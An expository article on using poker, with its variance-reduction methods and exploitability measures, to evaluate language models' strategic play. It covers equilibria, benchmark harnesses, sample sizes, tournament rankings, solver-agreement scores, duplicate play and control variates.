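# Using poker AI's variance reduction and exploitability measures to evaluate strategic reasoning in language models

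## What poker programs are measured on

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see. The mathematicians Émile Borel and John von Neumann, whose papers in the 1920s began game theory, wanted a mathematical reason for bluffing. From 2006 to 2018, computer scientists held an annual competition in which poker programs played one another.

A poker program's skill is hard to measure for two reasons. Luck often puts the weaker player ahead over a few hundred hands, and a serious weakness can go unnoticed for years if no opponent looks for it. Researchers developed ways to subtract the luck from scores and to calculate how badly a strategy could lose. Evaluators now face the same two problems when they use poker to test the strategic reasoning of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

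### Why good players randomize

Poker, unlike chess, is a game of *imperfect information*, which means a player has to act without knowing everything that has happened so far, above all which cards the opponent holds. Two deals that differ only in the opponent's cards look identical to the player, so the player cannot treat them differently. An *information set* is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. A *strategy* gives the probability of each action in every information set, including those that may never come up.

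A chess player in principle never needs to randomize, because some fixed plan is always at least as good as any random one. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, points out that this often fails when players hide information from each other. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. It counts as a game of hidden information because moving at the same time is equivalent to one player moving first and concealing the move. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so the *expected value* of paper, its average result over many rounds, is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Rock would average 0 and scissors −0.25. Always throwing paper is therefore a *best response*, a strategy that does as well as possible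 against this particular fixed strategy, but it loses to a player who notices and switches to scissors.

The only strategy an opponent can't exploit in rock-paper-scissors is to throw each shape with probability one third. Every reply then averages zero. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes their strategies a *Nash equilibrium*. Rock-paper-scissors is also *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same expected result, called the *game value*, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

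An equilibrium strategy in such games earns at least the game value on average, whatever the opponent does. Poker favours one seat over the other, but players swap seats, so someone who plays an equilibrium strategy from both seats cannot lose on average. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players, which is one reason so much of the research studies two-player games.

### Three poker games

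Harold Kuhn published the simplest of them in 1950. Kuhn poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player bets one more chip or checks (passes without betting). After a bet, the second player calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). After a check, the second player can check or bet, and the first player answers a bet by calling or folding. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

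Even Kuhn poker involves *bluffing*, which means betting with a weak hand. The weakest hand is a jack, which loses every showdown. To find how often the first player should bet it, suppose that player bets a jack with probability *b*, a king with probability *c*, and never a queen. The second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of 2(*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*). The two choices are equal when *c* = 3*b*, or one bluff for every three bets with the king. If the first player bluffs less often, the second player should always fold the queen, and bets with the king win nothing extra. If the first player bluffs more often, the second player should always call, and the bluffs lose money. A similar calculation shows that the second player must call one bet in three with the queen, because at any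 lower rate the first player would profit from bluffing with every jack. At equilibrium the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the game value for that player is −1/18.

Leduc hold'em adds a second betting round. The deck has six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Players ante one chip, receive one private card and bet in units of 2. Then a public card appears and they bet in units of 4, with at most two bets in each round. A private card that pairs the public card wins; otherwise the higher private card wins. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, count 12 information sets in Kuhn poker and 288 in Leduc. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, give 936 for Leduc because they count two cards of the same rank as different cards. The game is small enough for a computer to calculate equilibria and best responses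 exactly, so researchers often test methods on it.

The third game, heads-up no-limit hold'em (HUNL), is a form of Texas hold'em that people play for money. It has two players, and either may bet any amount up to all their chips. Before the deal, one player posts a small forced bet, the small blind, and the other posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player gets two private cards from an ordinary deck, and a betting round follows. Three public cards (the flop) come next, then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a betting round after each stage. The player who posted the small blind acts first before the flop and second in later rounds. At the showdown, each player makes the best five-card hand from the seven cards available. Research matches usually reset both players' chips before every hand, so each hand is a separate game.

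*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models play one another, and includes the following complete hand. GPT-5 mini posted the small blind of 1 chip and held two tens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted the big blind of 2 and held the queen and four of clubs. GPT-5 mini raised to 6 and Claude called. The flop was a queen, a seven and a six. Claude checked, GPT-5 mini bet 4, and Claude called. The turn was an ace, and both checked. The river was a four, which gave Claude two pair. Claude bet 10, GPT-5 mini called, and Claude won the pot of 40 chips, 20 of which it had put in itself.

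Unlike Leduc, this game is too large to enumerate. Even the limit version, which fixes the bet sizes, has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points.

### Units

Stakes vary, so researchers measure winnings in big blinds. A win rate in bb/100 is the number of big blinds won per 100 hands. The other common unit, mbb/hand (often written mbb/g, for "per game"), is thousandths of a big blind won per hand. 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand.

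*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at HUNL against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that plays close to equilibrium. The best of them, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 bb/100, which is 0.16 big blinds per hand, or 160 mbb/hand. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is an average loss of 16 chips per hand.

Strong professionals win around 5 bb/100, according to Provost and colleagues. In their test, an agent that folded every hand lost 64.6 bb/100, a little less than the 75 it would have lost if the opponent never folded first. In the hand between GPT-5 mini and Claude, one player won 20 chips, or 10 big blinds, from the other. A strong professional would take 200 hands, on average, to win that much. Any win rate from a modest number of hands therefore needs a standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimated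 average and the true one.

### Two questions about a player

Poker researchers measure two things about a program. The first is how much it wins on average against a given opponent. The program being tested is called the *evaluated agent*, and the fixed player it faces is the *reference opponent*. The second is *exploitability*, which is how much the agent would lose to an adversary who knew its strategy perfectly and played the best response to it. This adversary knows the probability that the agent bets each hand in each situation, but can't see the agent's cards.

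The answers can differ widely. Someone who always throws rock averages exactly zero against a reference opponent who throws each shape a third of the time. Their average result would therefore not distinguish them from a perfect player, however many rounds they played, yet an adversary who knows the habit wins every round. Provost and colleagues use the same game to explain what their own benchmark measures. A *value error* is an action that loses chips even to an equilibrium opponent. A *frequency error* is the use of sound actions in the wrong proportions, which loses no chips until an opponent adapts to it. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so a model's losses to it reflect only value errors. A model could eliminate those losses and still be easy for another opponent to exploit.

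### How a language model takes a seat

A language model plays through a harness, software that describes the hand in text, reads the model's answer and passes the action to the game. Provost and colleagues send the model a structured record of its two cards, the public cards, the pot, the stacks, the legal actions and the betting so far. The model returns a sentence or two of reasoning, an action and, for a bet, an amount. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write the hand out in the format of the poker site PokerStars, which was probably in the models' training data, and the models must work out which actions are legal. Some prompts also try to keep models from refusing to gamble. The one in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the game as a closed research simulation.

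Harnesses handle unusable answers differently, and this can greatly affect a model's score. In Game Arena, a model that chooses an illegal action gets a second try. If that action is also illegal, the harness checks, or folds if there is a bet to meet. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), the harness checks or calls whenever it cannot find an action in the reply or the reply runs too long. For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it found an action 107 times and failed 125 times. The fallback rule therefore made more than half of that model's decisions, and the score in the table largely reflects the rule rather than the model.

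The evaluations also differ in how much memory they give a model. *PokerSkill* (2026) keeps the conversation going within each hand. Game Arena shows a model up to 100 hands of history, and reveals both players' cards after every hand so that the model can learn its opponent's habits. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seats seven models at one table and lets each keep a notebook, which it can carry from one session to the next. With notes from earlier sessions, GPT-5.4 did better and Kimi K2 did worse, though ten sessions were too few to rule out chance. Each evaluation therefore tests a model together with a particular prompt, memory and set of fallback rules.

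Its actions are easy to record, but its strategy is not. An equilibrium program for Leduc is a lookup table, and anyone can read off how often it bluffs with a jack. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it acts, and the action depends on where those thoughts lead. The probability of a bet is a sum over every reasoning text *r* that the model might have produced:

P(bet | situation) = Σᵣ P(*r* | situation) × P(bet | situation, *r*)

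Nobody can list all those texts, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which studies models playing a board game, estimates the sum from 128 samples per prompt. This is workable but coarse. If the true probability is one half, the estimate is typically off by four or five percentage points. It is also expensive. *PokerSkill* puts the cost of GPT-5.5 at about 30 cents a hand, so sampling every decision 128 times would cost about $38 a hand. Researchers can't avoid this by inspecting the internals of commercial models. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) notes that providers return summaries of the reasoning and do not disclose the weights or all the settings that govern random choice.

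Foster's own experiments give reason to care about those hidden probabilities. He had six models play a version of matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to differ, so equilibrium play has to be random. In every sampled reply, Gemma 4's written reasoning worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then argued for a single action. In a simpler task, he told the models what probabilities to use. When these were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose the more likely option. With a random number tool, it followed the stated probabilities about as closely as chance allows.

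Neither Provost and colleagues nor Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave their models such a tool. In poker, unlike in matching pennies, players can use their private cards as a substitute. A Leduc player who always bets with one jack and always checks with the other is deterministic, but to an opponent who can't see the cards, this player bluffs with half of all jacks. The top models do not seem to have made much use of this. Facing a raise before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could have inferred from its bets how strong its hand was.

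## Choosing an opponent, a score and a number of hands

Poker evaluations of language models use three main kinds of score. The first is the model's winnings against one fixed strong opponent. The second is its winnings or rating in a round robin, in which every model plays every other. The third, which requires no matches, is the share of prepared situations in which the model picks the same action as a *solver*, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play. These scores can rank the same models differently, and the first two are unreliable without enough hands.

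### How many hands

The simplest case is one model against one opponent. Let SD be the standard deviation of a single hand's result, in big blinds. If the hands are independent, their variances add, so the total over *n* hands has a variance of *n* × SD² and the average per hand has a variance of SD²/*n*. The standard error is the square root of that:

SE = SD / √*n*

Over thousands of hands, the average lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true win rate about 95% of the time. An evaluator who wants a 95% interval of a given half-width can therefore set the half-width equal to 1.96 × SD / √*n* and solve for *n*:

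*n* = (1.96 × SD / half-width)²

The SD is large in HUNL because most hands end in a small pot, but in a few the players' whole stacks are at stake. If a player were equally likely to win or lose a full stack of 100 big blinds in one hand out of a hundred, and broke even in the other ninety-nine, the SD would be 10 big blinds per hand. The calculations below use this figure unless another is given.

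Published results give some support for it. Slumbot is a poker program that researchers often use as a fixed opponent. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent*, a table of results against it, lists a win rate of 13.4 bb/100, plus or minus 12.9, for a language model called SpinGPT over 30,000 hands, which implies an SD of 11.4. Two other rows imply an SD of only about 2.5, which is hard to believe for raw winnings. Perhaps those researchers corrected for luck, or perhaps the column mixes different kinds of interval. Evaluators are safer calculating the SD from their own hands and publishing it.

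A strong professional wins around 5 bb/100, so a 95% confidence interval of ±4 bb/100 would just separate one from a player who breaks even. That interval is ±0.04 big blinds per hand. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, it requires (1.96 × 10 / 0.04)², or about 240,000 hands.

The cost of that many hands depends on the models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Game Arena now runs its tournaments, and puts the price of a 100-hand poker episode between two language models at $35.51. Poker made up a fifth of the episodes across ten games but 72.5% of the $1.438 million total cost. At $35.51 per 100 hands, the formula gives the following budgets.

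| Half-width (bb/100) | Hands at SD 10 | Hands at SD 20 | Cost at SD 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,604 | 38,416 | $3,400 |
| 10 | 38,416 | 153,664 | $13,600 |
| 4 | 240,100 | 960,400 | $85,000 |
| 1 | 3,841,600 | 15,366,400 | $1.4 million |

Halving the interval takes four times as many hands. Methods for subtracting luck matter a great deal because halving the SD cuts the number of hands needed for the same interval by three quarters.

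To reduce the cost, the model can write a poker program that plays in its place, since hands between ordinary programs cost almost nothing. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues) uses this method with six-player tables, and Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first. But the score then depends on software engineering as well as poker, and does not show how the model itself would play.

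The formula holds only if the evaluator fixes *n* in advance and the hands are independent. Tests of language models can easily break both conditions. Stopping once the result looks clear produces too many false findings. In Game Arena, a model sees the earlier hands of its 100-hand episode, so a wrong idea about the opponent in hand 10 can hurt its play in hands 11 to 100. If the results of any two hands in an episode have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 99*r*. A correlation of just 0.01 nearly doubles the variance and the number of hands required.

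Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues handle this with a *block bootstrap*. They draw whole episodes at random, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculate the win rate. They do this many times, and the spread of the win rates gives the interval. Because the episodes stay intact, the interval reflects any dependence within them.

### Playing a fixed opponent

A fixed opponent makes scores comparable over time, because a model tested in December faces the same player as one tested in March. Nobody has to rerun the old models when a new one comes out.

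The score depends heavily on the opponent. Against a program that folds too often, a model can score well just by bluffing constantly. GTO Wizard AI has no such obvious weakness, but it doesn't punish frequency errors, where a model mixes its actions in the wrong proportions. Scores against a fixed opponent also don't show which of two models would beat the other. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always throws rock and one who always throws paper both break even on average against an equilibrium player, even though the second would always beat the first.

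Before language models, the strongest fixed opponents for a poker program were human professionals, but matches against them took a long time. In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The match took 20 days, at about 1,500 hands per person per day. The professionals split a $200,000 prize pool according to their results, thevergetoday reported. Libratus won by 147 mbb/hand, which is 14.7 bb/100. With an SD of 10 bb per hand, the standard error is 2.9 bb/100 and the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 20, so the program was clearly ahead. The result against any single professional is much less precise, because each played only 30,000 hands, which gives an interval of ±11 bb/100.

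Two years earlier, professionals had beaten another Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, by just over 9 bb/100 in 80,000 hands. Whether that margin is statistically significant depends on the standard deviation. If it is 10 bb per hand, the 95% confidence interval is ±7 bb/100, which excludes zero, but if it is 15, the interval widens to ±10 bb/100 and includes zero.

### PokerBattle.ai

Most public contests between language models have been far shorter. In 2025 the developer Max Pavlov ran PokerBattle.ai, in which nine models each had $100,000 in play money and played no-limit hold'em for five days. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists 3,799 hands for each model, and tbreak's *openai o3 wins ai poker tournament*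 lists blinds of $10 and $20.

With a big blind of $20, o3 won 1,835 big blinds over 3,799 hands, or 48 bb/100. If the standard deviation is 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error is 10/√3,799 = 0.162 big blinds per hand, or 16 bb/100. The 95% interval for o3 runs from about 16 to 80 bb/100. Taken alone, this suggests that o3 was better than the average of this field.

TechRadar attributes o3's victory to the most consistent play, but o3's lead over Claude is too small to show that it played better. The lead was $3,050, or 4 bb/100, which is a quarter of the standard error of either score. The standard error of the difference is larger still, at about 24 bb/100. When nine equally volatile players share a table, each one's gains are the others' losses, so the SD of the difference between two of them is 1.5 times the SD of one. Two equally good players would finish at least 4 bb/100 apart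 more than 85% of the time. An interval of ±4 bb/100 on the difference would take about 540,000 hands, some 140 times as many as they played.

The SD may also have been well above 10. Tbreak calls the $100,000 a starting stack, which would be 5,000 big blinds, fifty times the usual amount. TechRadar calls it a bankroll, so the models may have brought only part of it to the table. If they could bet much of it in one hand, a few very large pots could have decided the ranking. At an SD of about 15, o3's profit stops being distinguishable from zero. At 20, the standard error is 32 bb/100 and o3's interval runs from −15 to 112, so even its profit could be luck.

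Another problem is that o3 was singled out only after it came first. If all nine models had a true win rate of zero, the best of nine independent results would still average about 1.5 standard errors above zero. That is 24 bb/100 at an SD of 10 and 48 bb/100 at an SD of 20, and o3's actual score was 48.

An evaluator can allow for this by setting a higher threshold for the winner. With nine equal players, the chance that at least one finishes more than 1.96 standard errors above zero is about 20%, compared with 2.5% for a player named in advance. Bringing that chance back down to 2.5% requires a threshold of 2.77 standard errors, or 45 bb/100 at an SD of 10. So o3 just exceeds the threshold on the favourable assumption and falls far short on the other. In either case, its win rate would probably be lower in a rerun, because the winner of a short contest has usually benefited from luck as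 well as skill.

The top three models together won $99,128, nearly as much as the $100,000 that Meta's Llama 4 lost, which was its entire stake. They may not have won all of it directly from Llama 4, but without such a weak player they would have had far less to win.

### Round robins

A round robin removes some of these difficulties, since every model plays every other model one on one. The largest with a fully described method is the poker tournament that Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle held for Game Arena in early 2026. Ten models played HUNL, starting every hand with 100 big blinds. Each pair played 20,000 hands in episodes of 100, playing every sequence of deals twice with the seats swapped. The tournament totaled 900,000 hands, and each model played about 180,000.

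The organisers consulted professional players about the prompt, which instructs a model to maximise expected value and to play close to equilibrium unless it finds a way to exploit its opponent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that without such an instruction, a model might reasonably play to protect its chips or to entertain.

In the final table, "hands entered" is the share of hands in which a model voluntarily put chips in the pot. The last column shows how often it folded to a raise when it was the big blind.

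| Model | bb/100 | Hands entered (%) | Big blind folded to a raise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96 | 8 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 87 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 69 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 55 | 44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 81 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90 | 21 |

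With 180,000 hands and an SD of 10 bb per hand, the standard error is 2.4 bb/100, even before any reduction from reusing the deals. GPT-5.2's interval overlaps no other model's, so its first place is secure. The 2.6 bb/100 gap between o3 and Grok 4 could easily be chance. The two playing-style columns are a poor guide to skill, because o3 and GPT-5 mini have almost the same values in them but finished 125 bb/100 apart.

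These scores measure how much each model won from this field. The scores in a round robin add up to zero, so each model's winnings come from the others' losses. GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of all the losses in the table. It would have done better by folding every hand, which loses at most 75 bb/100. Its presence added an average of 10.5 bb/100 to the other nine scores, but some models gained much more than others because they were better at winning its chips. A model that scored +5.5 here might well have a negative score in a field without GPT-5 mini.

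*LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), an amateur tournament, shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Six models each played 1,000 hands against every opponent. GPT-5.2 won 143 bb/100, and DeepSeek's chat model lost 318 bb/100, supplying 88% of the other models' profit. Ohanian warns that the matches were too short and suggests 5,000 to 10,000 hands per match. By the formula above, even 10,000 hands leave an interval of ±20 bb/100.

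The organisers of the annual competition for poker programs had met this problem with weak entrants. Spice and Froelich's *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* reports that the competition awarded two prizes. One went to the program with the largest total winnings. The other went to the winner of an *instant run-off*, which removes the program with the lowest winnings, recalculates the scores from the matches among the rest, and repeats until one is left. Total winnings favour programs that are good at beating weak players, while the run-off favours those that hold up against strong ones. Anyone with the results of each pairing can calculate both without playing new hands.

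A knockout is a much worse way to find the best player. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a televised-style bracket for the top eight models for the launch of the Game Arena tournament. According to *awesome poker ai*, a list of poker research on GitHub, o3 won the bracket although GPT-5.2 led the full results. This is unsurprising because a player with a 70% chance of winning each match has only a 34% chance of winning all three rounds.

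### Ratings and circular results

Evaluators can also ignore the size of a win and count only who won. Game Arena's results look quite different by this measure. GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent, but Grok 4, third in chips, had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It had won many chips from a few opponents, especially GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, even though Gemini 3 Pro finished 80 bb/100 above it.

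Counting the hands each model wins is a worse measure. In Ohanian's tournament, DeepSeek won 64% of its hands, the highest share of any model, but lost the most money because it won many small pots and lost the big ones.

To turn wins and losses into a ranking, Plomecka and colleagues use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every player *i* a strength γᵢ and sets

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

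They choose the strengths that best fit the results and convert each strength, γ, to the Elo scale used in chess with the formula 400 × log₁₀ γ. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. Their poker results cover 28 models and 29,932 episodes, each counted as a win, a draw or a loss.

Scoring each episode only as a win or a loss prevents one very large pot from dominating the score, but it counts an episode won by a single chip as much as one won by a thousand. If episode results follow a bell curve, discarding their size means that detecting a small edge takes about 57% more episodes. A small edge also has little effect on who wins a 100-hand episode. If the SD is 10 big blinds per hand, the total over 100 hands has an SD of 100 big blinds, so a player with a true advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands wins about 52% of episodes.

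A formula that gives each player a single strength also can't represent circular results. If A beats B 60% of the time, A's odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the formula makes A's odds against C 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If C actually beats A 60% of the time, the best fit gives all three players the same strength and predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong for all three. Playing more hands would not help, because the error comes from using a single strength per player.

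Such circles arise naturally when players have different weaknesses, as when one person always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors. The ranking then depends on who is playing. These three break even, but if a second scissors player joins, rock wins two of its three pairings and ranks first, while paper drops to last, even though nobody has changed how they play. A developer that enters several similar models could shift a poker ranking in the same way.

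The Game Arena results very probably contain a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. GPT-5 mini had a winning record against both Gemini models and a losing one against the other seven. There is a circle if either Gemini model had a winning record against any of those seven, which is very likely because Gemini 3 Flash made a profit overall. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings assume a single, transitive measure of strength and depend on the pool of models. A simple check is to publish the results of each pairing beside the ratings and see where the predicted win rates differ from the actual ones.

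Their combined leaderboard relies on the assumption even more, because it fits one strength per model across all ten games. In its first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating, 247 and 243. Head to head, Claude won most of the board games but GPT-5.6 Sol won 118 of 200 poker episodes, so the combined ratings gave little information about poker.

Tables with many seats need a different rating system. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play 20,000 hands at a table of ten, in games of 100 hands. The models began each game with 100 big blinds, carried their chips from hand to hand and sat out once they had lost everything. Vals AI rated them with TrueSkill, a Microsoft system that represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and an uncertainty, and updates the means after every game according to the order of finish. New players start at 1,000,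 and GPT-5.2 came first with 1,132.

Ratings based on finishing order are noisy. There were only about 200 games, and Vals AI saw one model win under one seating arrangement and go out early under another. It repeated the same shuffles with different seatings to balance luck and position, but the same cards can still produce very different results. In one repeated deal, a pair of aces in the same seat brought anything from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467, depending on which model held them and what the other nine did. Finishing order also rewards slightly different play than chip winnings do, since a player short of chips may move up a place by folding until others go broke.

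GPT-5.2 finished first in all three of these tournaments, so its lead does not seem to depend on one format. Results for lower-ranked models were less consistent. A version of DeepSeek V3.2 with extended reasoning earned a rating of 1,090 at Vals AI's ten-seat table, while the DeepSeek V3.2 in Game Arena lost money heads-up. The settings, opponents and number of seats all differed, and the published scores don't show how much each mattered.

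### Agreement with a solver

The third kind of score needs no opponent and avoids most of the luck. *POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em, 1,000 before the flop and 10,000 after it. The correct answer is the action that a near-equilibrium solver chose more than half the time, and the set leaves out situations with no such action. It is also balanced so that folding, calling, checking and betting are each correct equally often. On hands sampled from ordinary play, a model that always folded would have scored close to 90%.

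GPT-4 chose the right action 65.5% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, on solver decisions, and it reached 80.6%. With 11,000 questions, the sampling error on these figures is below one percentage point. A match would take hundreds of thousands of decisions to reach that precision, which makes the test attractive for checking a model repeatedly during training.

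One test of whether a higher score means better poker compared three versions of the Llama model from different stages of training, with scores of 61%, 70% and 81%. Each pair played 50,000 hands, and the higher-scoring version won every match, by 25 to 51 bb/100. With an SD of 10 bb per hand, the standard error is 4.5 bb/100, so these differences are real. But all three versions came from a single model learning from the same data, so the result is much weaker evidence that the score can rank models that learned to play in different ways.

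The match between the trained Llama and GPT-4 suggests why. GPT-4 won by 22 bb/100 despite its lower score, but they played only 1,000 hands, which gives a standard error of 32 bb/100, so Llama may have been the better player. The individual hands are more informative. GPT-4 often made a *donk bet*, a bet into the opponent who raised last before the flop. Solvers seldom do this, so Llama had hardly seen it in training. GPT-4 made the bet in 15 of its 60 chances and won all 15 hands.

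Zhuang and colleagues explain the reversal with rock-paper-scissors. One player always throws rock. The other throws rock half the time and scissors half the time, which is closer to the equilibrium, but never wins a round. Moving closer to equilibrium protects a player only once the player reaches it. Until then, a model can agree more closely with the solver and still lose to a cruder opponent whose habits happen to exploit its remaining mistakes.

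The scoring rule can also penalise a harmless choice and reward a risky one. If a solver bets 60% of the time in some situation and checks the other 40%, a model that always bets gets full marks, while one that copies the solver's proportions exactly gets 60%. The solver mixes the two actions because they earn the same or nearly the same amount, so checking is not a value error, but always betting may be a frequency error.

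Zhuang and colleagues argue that any near-equilibrium player must agree with their answers. That holds when the solver nearly always picks one action, but not when it picks that action only 55% of the time. Scoring by agreement also counts every disagreement equally, whether it loses a fraction of a big blind or a whole stack. An evaluator who has the solver's estimates of what each action earns can fix both problems by scoring the expected loss from the model's choice instead. The result is in big blinds, like a win rate, and the model loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good actions.

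## Removing the luck of the deal

Much of the noise in a poker score comes from the cards, whose probabilities are known. Evaluators can use those probabilities to take luck out of a score, even when they know nothing about how the players choose their actions.

### Playing each deal twice

In *duplicate play*, two players play a deal, then swap seats and replay the same cards. Bridge tournaments compare pairs of players in a similar way, and the annual competition for poker programs adopted the idea.

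In the earlier hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 20 chips from GPT-5 mini with a queen and a four against two tens. If they replayed it with seats exchanged and the same betting up to the river, Claude would hold the tens. If it then folded to the final bet of 10, it would lose 10 chips, where GPT-5 mini had lost 20. Claude would average +5 chips per hand over the pair, entirely because of that fold.

Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be a model's results in the two playings, each with standard deviation SD, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The variance of their average is

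Var((*X*₁ + *X*₂) / 2) = (SD² + SD² + 2ρ × SD²) / 4 = SD² × (1 + ρ) / 2

The results of two hands with fresh cards are uncorrelated, so their average has a variance of SD²/2. For the same number of hands, duplicate play therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ. This reduces the variance only if the correlation is negative, which it usually is with two players, because the player with the better cards in one hand gets the worse cards in the other.

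The gain can be large in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes. In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan had two programs play each of 400,000 deals twice. The standard deviation was 4.75 big blinds for a single hand and 1.64 for the average of a pair, which implies a correlation of −0.76 between the two results. For the same number of hands, playing in pairs therefore cut the variance about 4.2-fold. The paper reports an 8.4-fold reduction because it compares a pair with a single hand.

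Duplicate play helps much less in no-limit poker. *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) analysed 21 pairings from the 2011 computer competition and found that duplicate play reduced the standard error by 2% to 33%, with a median of 9%. At the median, the correlation is only about −0.18 and the evaluator needs 18% fewer hands.

Duplication stops working once the players act differently in the two playings. If the player with the queen and four folds before the flop the second time, the river card that decided the first playing never appears. In no-limit, the same cards can produce a small pot once and an all-in the next time. Duplication also doesn't remove the players' own randomness, since a model that bluffs half the time in some situation may bluff in one playing and check in the other.

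The model must also play the deal the second time with no memory of the first. In a two-player game, its opponent now holds the cards it held before, so a model that recognises the deal knows both hands and the public cards to come. Human players can't erase their memory of a deal, so in the Claudico and Libratus matches, according to Schmid, the organisers had pairs of professionals play opposite sides of the same cards in separate rooms.

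An evaluator can reset a language model by opening a new conversation, but must also clear any notebook or hand history. Softmax, which runs a poker ladder for AI programs, deals the two hands of each pair one after the other, which is sound only if the programs carry nothing over from the first hand to the second. Game Arena repeats whole sequences of 100 deals, so the history has to be empty when the second sequence begins. Even then, a model that learns during a sequence may learn different things from the two sets of cards and play differently, so the luck cancels out less completely.

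Full duplication becomes impractical with more players, because three players can sit in 6 orders, six in 720 and ten in more than 3.6 million. Vals AI used ten shuffles with ten random seatings each for its first ten models. For new models, it reused earlier shuffles in 20% of the games. Chips carried over between hands, so models were soon playing the same cards with different stack sizes.

Replaying each deal in every seating order doesn't always reduce the standard error. In Davidson and colleagues' data on three-player limit hold'em, using all six orders increased it for five of nine programs. This means that, for each of those five, the program's results on the same deal were, on average, positively correlated.

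### Control variates

Instead of replaying a deal, an evaluator can calculate how lucky it was. A *control variate* is a quantity *Y* that moves with the result *X* and has a known average, μ. The strength of a player's starting cards is one example. The corrected score is

*Z* = *X* − *c* × (*Y* − μ)

where *c* is a constant. Since *Y* − μ averages zero, *Z* has the same average as *X* whatever the value of *c*. Its variance is

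Var(*Z*) = Var(*X*) − 2*c* × Cov(*X*, *Y*) + *c*² × Var(*Y*)

The covariance, Cov(*X*, *Y*), is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. To find the *c* that minimises the variance, set the derivative with respect to *c* to zero: −2 Cov(*X*, *Y*) + 2*c* × Var(*Y*) = 0. The best coefficient is therefore

*c*\* = Cov(*X*, *Y*) / Var(*Y*)

Putting it back into the formula gives

Var(*Z*) = Var(*X*) − Cov(*X*, *Y*)² / Var(*Y*) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(*X*)

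A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, while 0.9 removes 81% and cuts the standard deviation by more than half. The evaluator can estimate *c*\* from the match itself. Davidson and colleagues note that this adds a bias, which vanishes as the number of hands grows.

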